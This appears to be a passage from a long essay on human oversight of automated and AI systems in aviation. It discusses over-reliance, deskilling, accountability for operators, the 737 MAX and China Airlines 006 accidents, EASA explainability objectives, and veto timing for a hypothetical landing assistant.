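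Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Her paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Airlines have since addressed part of the problem she described with regular simulator sessions. Her point about checking decisions has become stronger, because an operator could in principle learn the rules of a 1983 control program, while a learned model has no list of rules to study.

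### Losing track of a system that works

People who monitor automation are slower to notice and understand when something goes wrong, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The National Academies trace it to three causes. People monitor badly and trust the system too much, the system gives them poor feedback, and they are less engaged because they are not doing the work.

Greater reliability makes the problem worse. Suppose that a landing assistant chooses a wrong flap setting once in 100,000 approaches. A pilot who flies 250 approaches a year for 35 years has about an 8% chance of ever seeing this error. An airline group with a million approaches a year would have ten cases, nearly all of them with pilots who had never seen one. Endsley (2017), whom the National Academies quote, calls this the *automation conundrum*: as automation becomes more reliable and covers more functions,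 the people overseeing it become less likely to have the information they need to take over.

Other work competes for the operator's attention, often because companies buy automation to free people for other tasks. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform a tracking task and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The participants missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They noticed failures well when monitoring was their only task, but a pilot on approach always has other tasks.

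EASA's objective ET-02 requires that an AI system bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance. EASA considers reliance acceptable if the operator can still perform oversight, and it asks for tests to verify this. No useful system could meet the objective if "no risk" is taken literally, because people come to rely on anything that works. The test is more practical, but pilots who try a system for a week before its approval will watch it more closely than pilots who have used it for five years. EASA also asks for continuous safety assessment in service, which would be a better time to test for over-reliance.

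### Degree of automation and its costs

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the versions of automation within each experiment by *degree of automation*, which is higher when the machine does more of a given function or takes over later functions such as choosing and acting.

| Measure | Effect of a higher degree of automation |
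|---|---|
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
| Workload while the automation works | Lower, though the pattern is weaker |
| Performance after the automation fails | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Worse |

They called this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The costs were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to helping select an action. On EASA's scale, that is the step from Level 1A to Level 1B, at which point the AI does not yet carry out any actions. A pilot may therefore start to lose track of the situation once a system begins recommending flap settings, even though the pilot still moves the lever.

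Onnasch and colleagues combined levels of statistical significance, so their results show the direction of each effect but not its size. The experiments also predate modern AI. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the finding applies to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. It therefore remains uncertain how large the effect is for trained crews.

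The National Academies report that automating only part of a function gives people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem.

Safety can improve even when supervision gets worse. In the earlier cross-check example, two people left 10 uncaught errors in 10,000 actions. Suppose an AI makes only 10 errors in the same number of actions, but the pilot supervising it has become so inattentive that they catch only two. Eight errors remain, so the flight is slightly safer. If one of those eight caused an accident, however, investigators would find that the pilot was supposed to be watching and didn't notice the error.

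### Skill loss among professionals

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation kept these thinking skills better.

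*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The system only pointed out possible polyps, which is assistance in EASA's terms. If the AI caused the drop, professionals can lose skill even when they still perform every action themselves.

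In an EASA survey about eight hypothetical uses of AI, aviation professionals were concerned about de-skilling and accountability, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Their average acceptance of AI was 4.4 out of 7.

In objective ET-08, EASA tells applicants to assess the risk of de-skilling and counter it with training and practice in a controlled environment, with stricter measures at Level 2B than at Level 2A. Designers can also periodically return the work to the operator. The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual control improved engagement and helped people retain skills. For the landing assistant, an airline could have pilots configure the aircraft themselves on one approach in five, when traffic and weather allow. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise working out where they are and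 what comes next, because they are least likely to forget how to move the lever.

### How people supervise software agents

The largest body of measurements on supervising AI comes from programming, where an *agent* can edit files, run commands and test its own work. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent act without asking. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

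Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for when to step in. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so supervising it partly meant answering its questions.

These numbers do not show that experienced users supervise better. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they have less reason to interrupt. People who kept using the product may also have differed from the start from those who stopped, and Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users missed.

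An earlier Anthropic study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), found a similar shift among the company's own staff. Between February and August 2025, the number of actions Claude Code took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Yet more than half of the engineers surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some feared losing the programming skills they needed to check the agent, the same problem Bainbridge described in control rooms in 1983.

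Pilots would probably also check a reliable system's individual actions less as they become familiar with it. Training alone is unlikely to prevent this. In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

The way programmers intervene carries over much less well to pilots. A programmer can leave an agent for an hour, read the result and restore yesterday's files if it is bad, but a pilot has to catch a wrong flap setting within seconds and cannot undo the loss of altitude. Programmers also choose how much freedom to give the agent, whereas a manufacturer and a regulator would make most of that choice for pilots. However, airlines select pilots, test them regularly and give them procedures for monitoring, while few users of coding agents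 have such selection, testing or procedures.

### Accountability at Level 2 and Level 3

EASA states that at Level 2 the operator "consistently remains accountable for the operations". It considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice. At Level 3, EASA says the transfer of authority will require specific thought about who is accountable. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still said that regulators should ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

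Accountability here means having to explain what happened and face the consequences. A captain, for example, may have to explain a flight to the airline, defend a licence before an authority, or stand trial. EASA's Issue 02 deals with audits and risk management but leaves other matters, such as outside review of a company's accountability measures, to other European or national authorities.

The argument for leaving accountability with the operator is that someone present then has a clear duty to keep the flight safe. If the pilot, the airline and the manufacturer shared accountability for a landing equally, each might leave the problem to the others. Captains already answer for flights on which first officers, mechanics, dispatchers and others do much of the work. For air traffic management, the SESAR Joint Undertaking instead expects people and automation to "share responsibility" for safety.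 Automation can share the work of keeping aircraft apart, but nobody can question it under oath or suspend its licence, so a person or a company has to take its share of the accountability.

The comparison with a first officer has the same weakness. A first officer who makes a mistake also has to account for it, which limits how much the captain is blamed. If an AI replaces the first officer and the rules stay the same, the captain may have to answer alone for work that two people used to answer for.

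A person may therefore be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it, as Eding Yi points out in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026). For air taxis, Yi proposes that accountability follow the chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the company that deployed it, the regulator that approved the operation and the person expected to intervene. Regulators would specify which decisions a system may automate, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review. The proposal is not an existing rule, and it does not settle how to divide blame along the chain.

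### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing blame and protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

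In a later example, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to supervise it, had been looking at her phone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the car would not react to false alarms.

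The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and probably stopped the car. But Uber had given her the kind of job that Bainbridge had said people do badly, and had done little to help her stay attentive.

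Blame for an accident does not always stay with the operator. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, some early commentary focused on the pilots. Investigators found that software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of a faulty sensor, and that Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of misleading the FAA. Attention moved to the manufacturer largely because investigators had flight recordings and internal documents. EASA wants AI systems to record data for accident investigation, which would help establish whether the operator had a real chance to intervene.

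### Article 14 and its route into aviation law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people doing so must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
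- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The list is close to EASA's idea of oversight at Level 2, but stopping is harder in the air. A factory robot can halt where it stands, whereas a landing assistant that halts with the flaps half extended creates a problem for the pilot. In its safe state, the assistant might instead hold the current setting, announce this and hand over the task.

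The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

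Neither date applies to an airliner's cockpit, because Article 14 affects aviation through separate aviation rules. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 108* (2024), which took effect on 27 July 2026, the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 14, "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The duty therefore falls on the people who write aviation rules, and it will affect manufacturers only once those rules exist. NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards them. "Taken into account" also leaves more room to adapt the requirements than "applied" would.

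The original Article 108 covered only the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on aircrew and air operations. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the seven articles in full. The EU calls the extension a technical correction, but it matters for supervision because a stop button is of little use unless the rules for crews also require training in when to press it.

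Two gaps remain. First, the AI Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 108 does not carry this duty over because it is in Section 3, so aviation has to rely on its own rules for training and rostering. The second gap is in what counts as a safety component. The Omnibus says that a system has no safety function if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, this exemption holds only if a failure would pose no risk to health or safety. A manufacturer might describe its landing assistant as intended solely for such purposes, but a wrong flap setting near the ground would clearly pose such a risk.

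### Actions the operator had no time to veto

Suppose the landing assistant announces "flaps full" and acts after five seconds unless the pilot refuses. The pilot needs two seconds to finish reading back a clearance, two and a half to read the message and compare it with the speed, and one to reach the button. The refusal comes half a second late, so the override can't prevent the action even though the pilot used it correctly. The controllers who found CODA's five-second veto much too short had the same concern.

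It would be unfair to hold this pilot accountable for the choice of setting. The pilot could fairly be held accountable for related decisions, such as using the assistant in gusts beyond its limits, ignoring an earlier warning, or leaving a wrong setting in place after noticing it. If the pilot could have reversed the action safely, the time available to do so also matters, though some actions, such as sending a radio message, can't be reversed.

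Aviation already has a rule for one such case. When two airliners come dangerously close, their collision-avoidance systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the crews must obey even if a controller has told them otherwise. The controller has no time to review these instructions. Under international procedures, once a crew reports the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by it until it is over. Regulators moved the responsibility because the controller had lost control. The same reasoning applies to an AI that acts by itself, although the conventional system only tells pilots what to do and leaves the flying to them.

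EASA addresses the objection by requiring that a Level 2 operator be able to intervene in every action. A system that acts too fast for the operator to intervene would belong at Level 3, where accountability is an open question. EASA also advises announcing important actions beforehand, which would give the operator time to intervene. By this reasoning, operators would never have to answer for actions they could not have stopped.

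This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on how regulators decide what an operator can stop. EASA's description of Level 2 sets no minimum time, and its decision-height example leaves the pilot only seconds. EASA also accepts that in time-critical situations an explanation may come only afterwards, so the pilot may have to judge the action without knowing the reason. EASA is more demanding in its 2026 conference paper, where it says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

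Regulators could make the principle testable by requiring applicants to measure how often pilots stop a wrong action in time, using a simulator and busy crews who are used to the system. If most pilots fail, a regulator would have little basis for personally blaming the next pilot who fails. The manufacturer should then answer for the action, and the pilot only for how he or she used the system.

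European law already gives the pilot some protection. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines a *just culture* as one in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions that match their experience and training, but can be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The principle governs safety reporting and does not stop national prosecutors from bringing charges. A new EU directive lets victims seek compensation from manufacturers for defective software, including AI, without proving fault. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

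## What must the AI tell the operator about its actions?

An operator can stop a wrong action only after learning about it. Human colleagues volunteer much of this information in remarks and call-outs, but with a machine the operator sees only what its designers chose to display.

### Norman's argument about feedback

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes two imagined captains. One hands control to the autopilot, and the other to a first officer who flies by hand. An engine slowly loses power, so keeping the aircraft level takes increasing correction. The autopilot makes the corrections, and that captain notices only by chance. Norman expected the first officer to soon remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

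A remark that something seems unusual is useful even if the speaker does not know what is wrong. Norman cites a report that a captain filed with NASA's voluntary reporting system in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer mentioned that he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank, yet the level in the number 3 tank was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. A large fuel leak had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating.

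The autopilot had turned the wheel in full view of three people, but none of them had noticed. Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback rather than automation itself. He supported this with a crash in which automation played no part. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground short of an airport on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered call-outs, so his silence did not alarm the newly hired first officer. In a United Airlines simulator study where captains pretended to be incapacitated, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

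The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's point about feedback, but it weakens the contrast between his two captains because a first officer may also keep quiet, especially a new one flying with the boss.

Norman wanted continual feedback, closer to the informal talk of an experienced crew, rather than more alarms. An alarm usually has one threshold, and no threshold suits a slow change. A buzzer that sounded after the autopilot had used 10% of its available correction would go off in every patch of turbulence, and one that sounded only at 90% would leave pilots little time. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide continual feedback of this kind.

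He also argued that the automation of his day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence: it could take over a person's work, but it could neither handle every abnormality nor report its own difficulties. Norman later restated this as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". A Level 2A system could easily fall into this middle range. Current language models can easily produce a remark like the first officer's, but designers still have to decide which of an autopilot's thousands of small corrections to mention.

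### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman's example of lost engine power was China Airlines Flight 006, officially documented in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). On 19 February 1985, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, with 274 people on board, when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. The autopilot instead kept the aircraft level using the wings' ailerons and spoilers, which became less effective as the aircraft slowed.

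The captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled further to the right. The first officer told him that it was banking, but by then there was little time to recover. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet, mostly in cloud, before the captain regained control at 9,500 feet. He landed at San Francisco. The aircraft had major structural damage, and two people were seriously injured.

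The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had flamed out, and the crew had tried to restart it, so Norman's description of them as unaware of the developing problem is only partly right. They seem to have missed how much correction the autopilot was applying, which hid the effects. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

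These explanations are compatible. The captain should have watched his instruments, and a gauge showing "roll control: 80% used" would have been a better one to watch. The crew needed to know how close the autopilot was to its limit. A message that the wings were level would not have helped, because they were level for most of that time.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, gave pilots even less information. It operated when they were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface for up to about ten seconds to push the nose down. It stopped when a pilot trimmed the nose back up, then started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

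No light or message showed that MCAS was active. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned, but pilots were used to that because an older system, Speed Trim, also turns them in normal flight.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated the first crash, that of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. The crew of that earlier flight cut the power to the trim motor and reached their destination, but the captain wrote in the logbook that Speed Trim, the automatic trim system he knew about, was running in the wrong direction.

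The captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times. According to the investigators, he did not tell the first officer how much trimming this took when he handed over control. The first officer trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Here a person, too, had been making a growing correction without mentioning it, although both pilots were dealing with several alarms at once.

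The investigators found that guidance on MCAS was missing and that Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors. That alert would have pointed to the source of the trouble, though it would not have described what MCAS was doing.

Better feedback alone would not have made MCAS safe. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. MCAS was also conventional software, and its reliance on a single sensor was a design fault that no message to the pilots could have fixed.

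### Mode confusion

Pilots can also misunderstand a system that displays its state correctly. Most cockpit automation has several *modes*, settings that change what the system does with the same input. A pilot who misjudges the active mode can give an instruction that would be right in another one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied such errors in the 1990s, called a 1995 paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

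In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. Investigators could not prove what had happened, but they thought it likely that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was set to control descent rate instead. The aircraft would then have descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as intended. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate. Airbus later changed it to show the descent rate in four digits.

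Sarter and Woods pointed out that the problem grows as automation becomes more capable, because it changes modes without a direct order from the pilot. On Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude and then pulled the thrust levers back. The automatic throttle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer maintained the speed. The display showed "HOLD", but the crew did not realise that nothing was controlling the speed. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

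Training can leave gaps in an operator's understanding of automation. When Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a simulated Boeing 737 in 1994, most handled routine tasks well. The gaps in their understanding of the automation's modes appeared mainly in unusual situations under time pressure, when operators most need that understanding.

The landing assistant would therefore need to show more than a label such as "flaps: auto". The pilot needs to know whether the system will select the next flap setting by itself, what will trigger the change and what would prevent it.

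### Feedback in time for a veto

Informative feedback is part of EASA's definition of cooperation. Under Objective HF-04, the system must be able to ask the operator for a cross-check when procedures require somebody to validate the AI's decision. EASA modelled this on the "two man rule" in cockpits and control rooms. EASA values the rule for catching errors and for keeping the second person aware of what the first is doing.

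In its explanation of HF-04, EASA goes further than the objective and requires feedback from a Level 2A system to give the operator a chance to check, and if necessary refuse, "any decision/action taken". The time allowed must reflect how much the operator has to take in and how critical the action is, and the operator must still have good situation awareness after the check. The system should also choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the operator is listening to the radio.

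EASA does not say how much time is enough, but designers can calculate a minimum. Let *W* be the time between the message and the moment when the operator can no longer prevent the action. A veto is possible only if

*W* ≥ *n* + *r* + *a* + *s*,

where *n* is the time the operator takes to turn to the message, *r* the time to read and judge it, *a* the time to press the button, and *s* the time the system takes to respond. For the pilot in the earlier example, who missed a five-second veto, the first three add up to 5.5 seconds. If the system takes another half a second to respond, the total is 6 seconds, and a ten-second notice would leave 4 seconds to spare. Designers should use the times of slow, busy pilots for this calculation, since an average would leave many pilots without a veto.

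EASA's phrase "decision/action taken" is slightly imprecise, because the operator cannot veto a completed action, only reverse it. Reversing it may be enough for a flap setting at a safe height, but a radio message cannot be taken back once sent, so the AI has to tell the operator about an irreversible action before taking it.

The scope of HF-04 is also unclear. EASA introduces HF-04's group of objectives as applying to Level 2B, but its explanation names Level 2A. A manufacturer could argue that HF-04 does not cover flap settings if no procedure requires anyone to validate them. The explanation refers to *any* decision or action, which suggests that EASA would disagree.

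### The objectives on explanation

EASA sets ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, for what it calls *operational explainability*, which means giving operators understandable information on how the AI reached its results. Engineers and accident investigators need a more technical account, which EASA covers separately. The third column of the table applies each objective to the imaginary landing assistant.

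| Objective | What the applicant should do | Landing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out how much explanation each task-related output needs | Explain an unusual flap setting more fully than a routine one |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | Display "flaps 3", not "3" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant enough for the operator to judge the decision or action | Show the speed beside the limit for the next setting |
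| EXP-13 | Choose the level of detail to suit the task, situation, operator's expertise and trust | Use a few words near the ground |
| EXP-14 | Let operators adjust the detail, where the system can be customised | Let the pilot choose short or full messages before descent |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations become available | Give the reason for a delay in extending the flaps while the delay lasts |
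| EXP-16 | Let operators request an explanation or more detail | Provide a "why?" button |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Display the reason that actually determined the setting |
| EXP-18 | Provide training and procedures for warnings about operating limits and low confidence | Rehearse taking back the flaps after a warning |
| EXP-19 | Inform operators of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them | Warn of excessive gusts before the flaps start to move |

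For EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation could include the goal of an action, the assumptions behind the AI's training, its usual reasoning, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made between risk and cost, and the sources of its data. Knowing the data sources also matters in today's cockpits, because two pilots who get their weather information from different sources may disagree without knowing why.

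EASA accepts that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and that a very short one may confuse the operator, so designers have to find a compromise. It wants concise explanations when time is short and more detailed ones when the operator has little to do. Designers can fix the amount of detail, let the operator set it beforehand, or have the system adapt it to circumstances within predefined limits.

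One of EASA's criteria for the level of detail, the operator's trust in the system, is questionable. EASA notes that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. This is plausible, but setting the level of detail this way would give the least information to complacent operators, who are the least likely to notice an error.

EXP-17 concerns the validity of explanations, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. A learned model does not necessarily produce a readable reason for its output, so designers may add separate software to generate one. Suppose the assistant delays the flaps because of a faulty wind reading, but the added software displays "speed too high". The pilot checks the speed, finds it slightly high and looks no further. Without an explanation, the pilot might have kept looking. EASA devotes one sentence to this objective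 and suggests no means of compliance alongside it, although it does so for most of the others.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 deal with the AI's limits. Developers define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions for which they built the system. They monitor whether its inputs stay within that range, as well as its confidence in its outputs. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI systems may stop giving answers when they reach these limits, or invent answers without telling the user. Monitoring would help in both cases. It would help less with errors inside the limits, such as when a plausible but false sensor reading could lead the AI to a wrong answer with high confidence.

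### Before, during and after an action

The timing rules in EXP-15 and EXP-16 start to apply before the flight. Operators learn in training how the system works, which lets them infer the reasons for its actions later. EASA calls this knowledge *latent explainability*. The Lion Air captain lacked it for MCAS and wrongly blamed Speed Trim.

In flight, the AI should inform the crew before it makes a decision or takes an action if the outcome affects the conduct of the operation. EASA gives the example of lowering the undercarriage, because the extended wheels change the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also gives the crew time to prepare and avoids startling them.

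*During* an action, the system should provide strategic information with long-term consequences. For example, if a virtual co-pilot is working out a new route around a storm, the pilot should learn about the plan as it develops. The more short-term and tactical an action is, the earlier the operator needs to know about it, so the system should announce a flap extension beforehand, as with the undercarriage.

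EASA describes four cases in which an explanation can come afterwards. The situation may be too urgent for the operator to benefit from an explanation in real time. The applicant may have another justified reason for the delay. The operator may ask for the explanation later, perhaps after pausing the AI. Or the designers may want to reinforce trust and update the operator's understanding of the situation.

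These rules can conflict. Suppose that an AI system flying an automatic landing decides at the last moment to go around. The decision changes the whole operation, so the pilot should know beforehand. But it is also urgent, so EASA sees no benefit in explaining it in real time. Designers can resolve the conflict by separating the report of an action from its explanation. The system should report "Going around" at once, and can give the explanation, "Vehicle on the runway", when the aircraft is climbing safely.

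EASA's timing rules use "information" and "explanation" almost interchangeably, which obscures the difference between reporting what the AI is doing and explaining why. A pilot deciding whether to intervene needs the report first. If the flaps are moving when the airspeed is too high, the pilot should stop them whatever the AI's reason was.

### Newer EASA texts

According to EASA, NPA 2025-07 responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Besides human oversight, that section covers transparency to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, in Article 13. In aviation, the deployer would usually be an airline or an air traffic control provider. Article 13 relies heavily on written instructions, which can contribute to latent explainability, but a pilot cannot learn from them that the flaps have just stopped. Aviation therefore needs its own rules for feedback in flight.

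EASA told Halldale that the NPA includes explainability and human-centred design to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and "can safely intervene when necessary". HF-04 has much the same purpose. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 still separates explanations for operators from those for engineers and investigators. The blog summarises operational explainability as the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. It adds that full transparency of a neural network would be useless to a pilot in flight.

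The principles therefore appear to have stayed the same since Issue 02. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 suggests that regulators ask applicants about alerts, explanations, override and training as parts of one human role. This grouping is sensible because an alert is little use to a pilot who cannot override the system's action or has never practised doing so.

### Commanded and achieved

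"Flaps 3" on a display could mean that the AI has chosen setting 3, that it has sent the command, or that the flaps have reached it. A pilot who confuses these meanings may continue an approach with the flaps in the wrong position.

The best-known example comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped through it. A light in the control room had gone out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. More than two hours passed before somebody shut a second valve and stopped the leak, and by then the reactor core was severely damaged.

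A system that carries out actions should display the *commanded* state and the *achieved* state separately, and take the achieved state from a sensor that measures the result. If the two still differ after the time the action normally takes, the system should report an exception. For actions that continue over time, the system should also display how much margin is left before it reaches its limit. The Flight 006 accident shows this need, because the autopilot achieved what it had been set to do until shortly before the aircraft rolled over.

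### An illustrative feedback log

The log below applies these distinctions to the imaginary landing assistant on a final approach in which the gear extends normally but the flaps jam. The times and messages are invented, not taken from EASA or a real aircraft.

| Time (seconds) | Kind of feedback | Message | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intention | "Gear down in 10 seconds" | Refuse, or let it continue |
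| 10 | Action | "Gear down commanded" | Prepare for more drag |
| 26 | Confirmed result | "Gear down and locked" | Compare with the separate gear lights |
| 30 | Intention | "Flaps 3 in 10 seconds. Speed 165, limit 185" | Check the speed; refuse if gusts call for less flap |
| 40 | Action | "Flaps 3 commanded. Position 2" | Watch the position change |
| 46 | Exception | "Flaps stopped between 2 and 3. Commands stopped" | Check the flap gauge; go around if necessary |
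| 50 | Explanation, on request | "Left and right flaps out of step" | Choose the right checklist |
| 54 | Handover | "Pilot has flaps" | Nothing further; the pilot has just accepted control of the flaps |

The pilot can veto an action only between the intention message and the action message. The confirmed result lets the pilot stop thinking about the gear. Without the exception message at 46 seconds, "Flaps 3 commanded" would stay on the display, and a busy pilot could think the flaps were set.

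The system cannot report the exception immediately. Suppose the flaps stop moving at 44 seconds and the system waits two seconds to rule out a brief sensor error. A shorter wait would produce more false alarms, and a longer one would leave the pilot less time to go around. The designers have to choose the length of the wait for every action the system can take.

The AI explains the cause of the jam only when the pilot asks, because the exception already contains what the pilot needs to protect the flight. It states that the flaps are in an abnormal position and that the AI will not move them again. The cause becomes useful when the pilot starts a checklist. The pilot must accept the handover because otherwise the AI could give up control of the flaps without the pilot knowing that he or she was now responsible for them.

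The log contains eight messages in 54 seconds, while the pilot also has to fly and listen to the tower. If the assistant took two seconds to speak each message aloud, it would be talking for 16 of those seconds. Designers could show actions and confirmed results only on the display, and reserve speech for intentions and exceptions. They would need experiments to find out whether pilots perform better with the complete log or a shorter one.

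### Is communication essential to cooperation?

EASA writes that communication is not paramount for cooperation at Level 2A, yet it requires feedback that lets the operator veto the AI's actions. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a veto depends entirely on communication. The operator has to receive, notice and understand the AI's message, and the refusal has to reach the AI before the action does any harm.

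On the most charitable reading, EASA uses "communication" to mean only the sharing of ideas, arguments and strategies that it requires at Level 2B. In its comparison of the levels, EASA says that communication is not paramount for cooperation, then immediately adds that informative feedback is still expected. On this reading, a Level 2A system only has to signal what it is doing and receive a refusal, so a display and a button could be enough.

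This reading is probably what EASA intended, and it works for the landing gear on a normal approach. It works less well when the pilot wants to change an action rather than just stop it. A pilot who refuses "flaps 3" because of gusts may want the system to stay at flaps 2 for the landing, or only to wait until the speed settles. A system with one refusal button cannot distinguish these two requests and may propose flaps 3 again ten seconds later. A second button for "not on this approach" would solve this without conversation.

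A more serious difficulty with a veto is silence, because the AI acts unless the pilot objects. It therefore treats a pilot who agrees, one who missed the message and one who has lost consciousness the same way. In a two-pilot cockpit, by contrast, the pilot monitoring lowers the gear after the pilot flying calls for it, so if nobody speaks, the gear stays up. The crew also treats a missing reply as a warning of incapacitation, which a system that expects no reply cannot do.

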